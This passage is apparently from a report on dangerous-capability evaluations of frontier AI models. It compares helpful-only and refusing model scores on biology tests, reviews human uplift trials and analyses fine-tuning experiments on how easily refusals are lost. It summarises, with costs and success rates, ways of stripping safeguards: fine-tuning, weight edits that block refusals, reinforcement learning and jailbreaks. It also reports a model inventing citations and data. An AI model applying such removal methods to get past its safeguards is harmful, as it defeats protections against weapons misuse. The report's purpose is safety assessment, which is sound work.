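The helpful-only version came from an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not directly compare performance" between this version and the final model, though it expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable, but without a comparison nobody would notice if the final model scored higher. Even if someone did, the cause could be either the final model's extra training or damage to the helpful-only version from removing its refusals. Anthropic could have checked for a difference with fairly little effort by giving the helpful-only version the RNA test, which the final model took without refusing.

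The scores also depend on how well one company elicits the model's capabilities. While preparing the Mythos 5 tests, Anthropic discovered that faulty tool calls had slightly lowered the scores it had published for Claude Opus 4.8. The error had gone unnoticed through a full release. Anthropic also says that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of revision, so a short automated test may understate what the model can do. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound.

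### Two ways of correcting for refusals at OpenAI

In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports two scores on tests of whether the model could help a novice with a known biological threat. The ordinary score counts every refusal as a failure, while the "refusal-adjusted" score counts it as a correct answer, so the model's real ability should lie between the two.

A reasonable rough estimate of the model's score without refusals assumes that it would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. If s is the ordinary score and r is the share of questions refused, the adjusted score is s + r, and the estimate is s ÷ (1 − r). The last column below applies this formula to OpenAI's figures, assuming that refused questions earned no credit in the ordinary score.

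| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Ordinary score | Refusals counted as correct | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 60.2% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 43.1% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 86.4% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 57.0% |

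The correction changes whether the model passes on only one test. On the 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, the 26.67-point gap equals 16 refusals. The model's ordinary score is well below the 80% threshold, but it would pass if it could answer at least 10 of those 16 questions correctly. On the published protocols, the model fails even if every refusal counts as correct.

Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it makes a model look more capable as its refusal training improves. A model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI noticed this effect with Astra, which refused more of these questions than earlier models did, and attributes most of the increase in some scores to Astra's safety training. The method provides a safety margin when refusals are rare but is nearly useless when they are common.

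OpenAI's second method is to test a helpful-only version. It does this for capabilities that could help an expert develop a new threat, because it has trained its models to refuse many requests in that area. On four of these tests, it published scores for both versions:

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
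| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |
| Which designed proteins will bind (being retired) | 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests, slightly worse on one and equally badly on the last. Anthropic skipped this check, and the result is reassuring about using helpful-only models as stand-ins, because removing the refusals neither damaged the model much nor uncovered much hidden skill. But the tests involve making predictions about laboratory data, and the small differences suggest that the ordinary model seldom refused them, so the results are little evidence about the safety gap on requests it would refuse.

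SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested pre-release versions of Astra for OpenAI, including a helpful-only version, with the production classifiers switched off. On SecureBio's own harder test of evading DNA screening, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.728, and the helpful-only version of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.726. OpenAI does not list the refusing Astra's score alongside the helpful-only score, though that comparison would have been the most informative.

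SecureBio also gave the virology questions with images to the ordinary pre-release version, which scored 57.8% with refused questions left out. The model therefore has three published scores on what appears to be the same test (55.78%, 57.8% and 63.11%), and the differences come at least partly from how the testers treated refusals. Mythos 5 scored 56%, close to the first of these, but that score came from a version with its refusals trained away, so ranking the two companies' models on these figures would mean comparing different things.

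### What Google reports

The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines Google's thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses similar wording, "without additional mitigations", which leaves open whether refusal training counts as a mitigation or as part of the model.

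For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google ran its full set of tests on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller set on the final version. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold. The answers were generally accurate but offered little new information and lacked the detail an attacker with few resources would need.

Google doesn't mention a helpful-only version or report refusal rates in its account of these tests, so readers can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro left out the missing details because it couldn't produce them or because it refused to. Google may know from internal work, but the published evidence supports only a claim about how the model behaves.

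Later disclosures have not always been more detailed. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the next model's card, criticizes Google for giving only a quick summary of these tests. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, which appears in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* for October 2026.

### Whether developers should publish both scores

Bowen and colleagues argued in early 2025 that every developer should report results with and without safeguards. A shorter version of their paper, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argues that people need the results without safeguards to prepare for a jailbreak or a theft of the weights, and the results with safeguards to know whether the safeguards work. If a developer doesn't have results with safeguards, it may not learn that they fail until a more dangerous model depends on them.

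Few companies at the time were testing models both with and without their refusals. Bowen and colleagues praised OpenAI's system card for its 2024 model o1 for comparing the two versions in detail. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but did not define the term or publish matching results for the released versions. Google reported only on the finished version of Gemini 1.5. Meta described its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that didn't specify which version it had tested. Some models that Meta had tested for hacking "without guardrails" still refused requests.

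To show what a pair of scores adds, the researchers tested four released models. As outsiders, they had no helpful-only versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the released models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

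| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and GPT-4o knew about the same amount of chemistry, but GPT-4o was several times more willing to use it. o1 refused about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although it knew far more, so a theft of its weights would have been more serious. Neither column alone shows both facts. With only 39 requests, the 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, but this is too small to explain the difference between GPT-4o and the rest.

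How a developer should respond to such results depends on the threshold it sets. If it accepts at most 60% on chemistry knowledge, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, but at 80% all four models might be acceptable. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* describes its cutoffs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, as arbitrary.

In 2025, asking a released model mild questions was a decent substitute for testing a helpful-only version, because models very rarely refused such questions. This method may be getting less reliable. Astra refused or sidestepped about a quarter of OpenAI's multiple-choice questions on hands-on biology, so an outsider who saw only its ordinary score would have badly underestimated its ability. As refusal training spreads to borderline subjects, outside testers will depend more on developers for access to helpful-only versions.

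Bowen and colleagues also consider reasons for not reporting both. One is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model can't do harm or that its safeguards are reliable. Anthropic reasons similarly when it explains that it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This is a fair way to decide on one release through a company's own servers, but it is less useful for judging how tightly to guard the weights or how much would go wrong if the safeguards failed.

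Another objection is that capability tests are too crude to be worth publishing, since better prompting could always raise the score. Bowen and colleagues answer that readers can treat the figures as minimums and leave a margin. Publishing could also help attackers, which is why OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards private. But a pair of overall scores gives an attacker very little useful information, and where even this seems risky, the researchers suggest publishing only whether the model crossed a threshold and giving the details to a government institute.

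The most practical objection is that a developer who makes a helpful-only model specially for these tests creates an attractive target for thieves. Bowen and colleagues accept this risk and recommend strict limits on access. The added danger is smaller than it may seem, because a thief with the ordinary weights could also try to train the refusals away. But a ready-made version would save that work, and it could leak from any tester who holds a copy.

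For the same reason, the researchers want government agencies to test these versions under strict security rather than have developers share them. In their 2025 survey, outside evaluators had mostly seen only the refusing version of each model. Anthropic now has outside evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and considers their findings when deciding whether to release a model.

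## Trials that measure whether the answers help people

A model can outscore virologists on an exam and still be of little use to someone who can't tell its good advice from its bad. It may also just repeat what a quick web search would find. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises red-teaming for overlooking both possibilities. An exercise usually stops once the model produces harmful text, so nobody learns whether a person could act on it. Red-team reports also rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. An uplift trial tests whether people can act on the model's answers and compares their results with those of people using ordinary tools.

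### How a trial works

The organisers recruit people, often novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the model and the internet, and the control group gets only the internet. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled and motivated, so the organisers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the model.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they assign a substitute task, such as writing a plan, answering exam questions, or making a harmless virus using techniques that would also work for a dangerous one. Experts then grade the work without knowing which group it came from, since a grader who expects the model to help might be too generous to participants who had used it.

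A written plan tests whether people can find and organise information. Laboratory work also tests their manual skill and judgement, and it exposes mistakes that a grader might overlook. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the people contribute anything or just pass on its answers.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. A model can also make people worse at a task.

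### Absolute and relative uplift

Suppose a model raises the success rate from 1% to 4% on a hard task and from 40% to 60% on an easier one. The relative uplift is greater on the hard task (fourfold versus 1.5-fold), but the absolute uplift is greater on the easier one (20 percentage points versus 3). If 1,000 people tried each task, the model would add 30 successes on the hard task and 200 on the easier one.

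Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it lets them compare tasks that are scored differently. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has made a task newly possible. In a small trial, a control group with no successes could easily be due to luck. Even if 5% of people could do the task unaided, there would be a 36% chance that nobody in a control group of 20 would succeed.

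### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes what was then the largest trial of this kind. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4.

Participants worked under supervision and had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. All but two participants finished in time. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would learn a whole process. An expert with a doctorate in virology graded the answers blind on scales of 1 to 10, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

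The experts used a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the ordinary GPT-4. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff took their phones.

Access to the model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes at once, though the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

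The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their model didn't refuse. Refusals, including a few technical errors that looked similar, appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. Giving some students the research-only version would have separated the two explanations, but OpenAI considered it too sensitive for anyone except the vetted experts.

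### Uneven results in 2025

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues collects results from several trials that Anthropic ran in 2025. In one trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 times as high as the control group. In a later trial of the same kind, the ratios were 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not significant, and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. On a different task, reconstructing a virus, the ratios were 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

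The newer models did better within each comparison, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio ranged from 1.32 to 2.1 across trials. A developer that set its limit at a ratio of 2 would have reached a different verdict depending on which trial it used.

### Novices in a laboratory

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. No one knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work. The research group Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

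The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before the assessors saw them.

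The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with access to models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small for a task this hard. Its organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore rules out a very large effect on the core tasks, but not a smaller effect that would still be worrying.

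Other measures tended to favour the model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059), and did so about six days sooner. The model group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models would raise success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome.

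Bad advice is a better explanation for the weak result than safeguards are. The models frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Safeguards probably had little effect because the models ran without safety classifiers and, although they could still refuse requests, the tasks were ordinary laboratory work with harmless materials. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of their help, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

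*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task. Judging by what people in the model group used in their last attempt, only 33 chose the right pieces of DNA, and 29 of those also chose a suitable method. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right pieces, but many of them had ordered several pieces, some of them wrong. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle.

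The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 in 29, or 41%, compared with 12 in 56, or 21%, in the original count. Many participants had failed at a purely computational step, where a model should be most useful. Better advice might not have doubled the success rate, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions, so a repeat of the trial could well show more uplift.

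Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience was never a strong defence. They distinguish manual skills, which a novice can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the control group learned to culture cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult. However, only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks.

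### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on eight sets of computer-based problems. The researchers, mainly at Scale AI and SecureBio, recruited 57 novices. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds and answered short questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They typically completed one long task each, under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

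Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on a virology test, where experts averaged 22.2%, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, where experts averaged 31.0%. The comparison with experts is less reliable than the one with the control group, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

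Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall effect as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high, a gain of about 12 percentage points.

People using the models often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with model assistance scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. People using models were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time.

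The models had their normal safeguards, but these seem to have made little difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The figure comes from software-assisted coding of what participants wrote, so it may miss people who met a refusal and didn't mention it. Some participants also had experience testing models or writing prompts. Even so, the safeguards didn't stop novices from getting substantial help with sensitive biology.

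### Why the two trials disagree

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares these two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so newer models don't explain the difference. A novice can do well on an exam by copying the model's correct answers, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the advice, and one bad step can ruin weeks of work.

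Comparing the trials by the ratio of success rates exaggerates their disagreement. The control group nearly always failed the computer tasks, so a large ratio was possible. In cell culture, 55.3% of the control group succeeded, so the ratio would have been only about 1.8 even if everyone using a model had succeeded. The absolute gains were similar, at about 12 percentage points on the computer tasks and 13.5 in cell culture, though the cell-culture gain could be due to chance.

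One of the computer tasks also fits the laboratory result. On a long virology problem, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that could be noise. Everyone had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the model's advantage, because people mainly had to read rather than search for information. In Active Site's trial, the control group had eight weeks to search.

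### Planning trials by other developers

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports a trial in which people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group had a search engine, another had a model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. Some of the model-assisted plans earned ratings equivalent to an expert's instructions, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

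In the revision test, nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come partly from the extra time.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a different baseline, another company's model. In a small trial, novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3. If attackers can already use Kimi K3, this is a sensible way to estimate what releasing Beam adds. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release could show little uplift while the total help available keeps growing.

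### Expert panels and trials for Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic used much smaller groups for Mythos 5 and generally gave them the helpful-only version, so refusals rarely got in the way. Its panels of specialists tried to use the model at each stage of weapons development and rated its help. In chemistry, they rated it at or near the level of a specialist. Two biology experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. These ratings draw on expertise that novices lack, but there was no control group, and the ratings depend on each expert's idea of what a specialist could offer.

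In the chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates, whom Anthropic classed as non-experts for this purpose, worked with the model. A control group of three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but doesn't publish the scores. With three people in the control group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the result.

In the biological trial, each of the five teams had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in acquiring and producing the agent. All five plans had critical gaps. Anthropic does not describe any teams that worked without the model.

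Another exercise used a beneficial task, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

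Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This was the company's strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might help with new weapons, but it is weak. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. All six teams also had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have compared with the specialists without it.

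Reviewers found that the model made arithmetic errors, invented citations and data, and gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions. It presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, so users had to rework the calculations to tell them apart. Reviewers also found that its plans were too complicated and too optimistic, and that it sometimes carried out a request despite noticing a flaw in it. Such errors would hurt a novice more than an expert, who might catch them. Anthropic expects better tools and prompting to reduce some of these errors, including the invented citations.

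### Slow, small and soon out of date

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a large human trial can take months, while developers release new models much faster. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025. By November, models had stopped making several of the mistakes that had held its participants back, but the study wasn't published until February 2026. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would often be waiting for results on a model it had already replaced.

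Making the trials more reliable would make them slower. Vaccaro and colleagues want enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a pilot study with volunteers, concludes instead that aiming for statistical power doesn't make sense, and that trials should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Detailed records are valuable, as the reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks showed, but a developer also needs to know whether the effect is large enough to act on.

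Even a precise ratio would not show how much the danger had grown. In the laboratory trial's companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The same forecasters had expected 27% of Active Site's model group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure, so their risk estimate is also uncertain.

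To keep up with new releases, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores and reserving human trials for spot checks and cases where the predicted uplift is worrying. Fitting a formula to make these predictions would take far more data than is publicly available. Their review lists nine sets of published results, on tasks ranging from weapons planning to computer security, and four of them do not include an effect size.

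## Fine-tuning experiments on how easily refusals are lost

Developers make helpful-only versions of their models for testing, but anyone with a model's weights can also make one by training the refusals away. Researchers do this to open-weight models to find out how hard it is and what the models can do afterwards.

As with a helpful-only version, good answers after retraining show that the knowledge survived refusal training, provided that the retraining was too small to teach it. Suppose a model with no knowledge of a subject trains on 50 examples, then takes an exam of 1,000 questions with four options each. Even if each example contained the answer to a different exam question, the model would get those 50 right and about a quarter of the other 950 by chance, scoring about 29%. A model that scores 80% after such training must have learned the subject earlier.

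Researchers found in 2023 that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals cheaply with little loss of general ability, and that even harmless training data sometimes weakened them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) cites costs of a few dollars for a commercial model that customers could pay to fine-tune and under $200 for an open model with 70 billion parameters.

### The gap in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

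Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap in ten models, five from Meta's Llama 3 family (1 to 405 billion parameters) and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion). They removed refusals in two ways. One was a short fine-tuning, and the other was a direct edit to the weights, without any training, that blocks the internal signal behind refusals.

The researchers took three measurements before and after removing the model's refusals. They measured knowledge using the multiple-choice questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. They measured compliance using 1,111 openly harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, with an automated judge deciding whether the model had complied. To check whether removing the refusals had damaged the model more generally, they had another model grade its answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

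The Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the models with refusals removed complied with up to 95%. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception, complying far more often than the others even before its refusals were removed.

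The gap between the original and fine-tuned models therefore widened with size. Most of the original models had an effective dangerous capability (accuracy times compliance) below 0.05. At 95% compliance, a model with 55% accuracy would score 0.52 and one with 85% accuracy would score 0.81. Refusals had hidden more capability in the larger models. A developer that tested only the original models would have seen roughly the same low score at every size and might have concluded that the largest was no more dangerous than the smallest.

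Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the trivia answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while editing the weights left quality about the same. A study that used only the multiple-choice scores would have missed this drop.

Both model families are now old, and their developers did not design the refusals to survive retraining. Dombrowski and colleagues also could not run the weight edit on the 405-billion-parameter model, so the result for the largest size comes from fine-tuning alone.

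### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the tests, which used the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could do a lot of extra training but could not build such a model from scratch.

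Such an attacker might remove the model's refusals or make it better at a dangerous subject, and the researchers treated these separately. To remove the refusals, they used a further stage of reinforcement learning, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving the model's scores on general benchmarks. To make the model better at biology, they trained it on expert material and taught it to make better use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

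They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model, o3. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. In cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

The effect of refusals was clearest on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the biology-trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The biology-trained version fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training on that task. It did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the rest. In separate tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points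 better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. There were no refusals to remove, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks. Training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges slightly, possibly by chance, and left it about 3 points behind o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. Retrying would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

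These results informed OpenAI's decision to release the models, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the maliciously trained versions stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability threshold. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

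Fine-tuning gpt-oss was a much harder test than measuring how often the finished model refuses, which is mostly what other open-weight developers had reported. The conclusion about biology was close. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High capability level, but it had just treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that level. The comparison with other open models also changed during testing. SecureBio found that the biology-trained gpt-oss generally beat DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model it had considered. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that they were competitive with the biology-trained gpt-oss.

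Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably understated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated what gpt-oss would add. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any one release looking decisive. The finding that gpt-oss was safe enough is little evidence about later models. On OpenAI's test of errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, every model in the 2025 comparison scored below the threshold that GPT-6 Astra has since passed.

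### Open-weight models in 2026

Removing refusals remained cheap as open models improved. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, the April 2026 paper *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* reports that an expert red-teamer cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% in about 10 hours, using less than $500 of computing. The researchers judged Kimi K2.5 about as capable as GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses.

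The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget at least 2,000 times as large, most of it for improving the model's skills rather than removing its refusals. An attacker who has a capable open model therefore gets most of the value from removing its refusals, which is the cheapest step.

Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, tested 27 models in a pilot published by the Combating Terrorism Center. Two of the models had been stripped of their refusal training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. The test used single questions with no follow-up, so it probably understates how often the intact models would eventually have helped.

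A model's size offers some protection against attempts to remove its refusals. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But an attacker could rent the hardware, or somebody could remove the model's refusals and offer it as an online service to anyone with an account. People have already removed the refusals from its trillion-parameter predecessor, Kimi K2. When the article appeared, no public test had shown how well K3's refusals would resist removal or what the model could do without them. The UK and US government AI institutes had tested the version on Moonshot's servers and found that it lagged well behind the best closed models at hacking, completing an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

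Attackers barely need to retrain some models to get past their refusals. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in areas including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

### Whether retraining teaches or reveals

The retraining itself could have taught the model something dangerous in any experiment whose training examples include good answers to harmful questions, as some of those in the Safety Gap Toolkit do.

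The toolkit's measurements suggest that retraining mostly removed refusals rather than teaching the models biology. Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge with a score that refusals don't affect, and accuracy hardly changed after retraining. It would have risen if the retraining had taught much biology. Models whose weights were edited to block refusals, without any retraining, provide an even better control. The editing supplied no examples or facts, but it raised compliance in the same way and left accuracy just as high.

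The gpt-oss study also tested how much deliberate teaching can achieve. In cybersecurity, where there were no refusals to remove, OpenAI used its own training methods and a large budget, but the gain was within the margin of error. A few hours of retraining aimed only at refusals is therefore unlikely to create an expert. However, gpt-oss had already had extensive training in the general skills needed for hacking, and a model with real gaps in its knowledge could learn more. The biology results are harder to interpret because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement there to removing refusals and to browsing, and a model that can search the web may find facts that are not in its weights.

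None of these studies included a comparison model that had never been taught the relevant knowledge. This omission matters most when developers claim to have erased knowledge. Ordinary refusal training isn't meant to erase knowledge, so tests before and after fine-tuning are strong enough evidence there.

### When getting past the refusals makes the answers worse

A jailbroken model sometimes gives poor answers, which could suggest that refusal training damaged its abilities after all. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this with subjects that have checkable answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy with that of the original model. They defined the loss as

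jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. A tax of 0 means that the jailbreak didn't reduce accuracy.

Some jailbreaks made models much less accurate. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The worst method caused a relative drop of 91%, which would leave an accuracy of about 8%. The largest relative drop in the study was 92%. Methods that got past the refusals equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so an attack success rate is a poor guide to how useful the answers are.

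The models still had their mathematical ability. When the researchers retrained them to answer the forbidden questions again, accuracy largely returned to its original level, and one prompt-only jailbreak also preserved most of it. The jailbreaks that lowered accuracy had changed the request or its context so much that the model reasoned badly. A model that answers well under one method must have the ability, even if it does badly under others.

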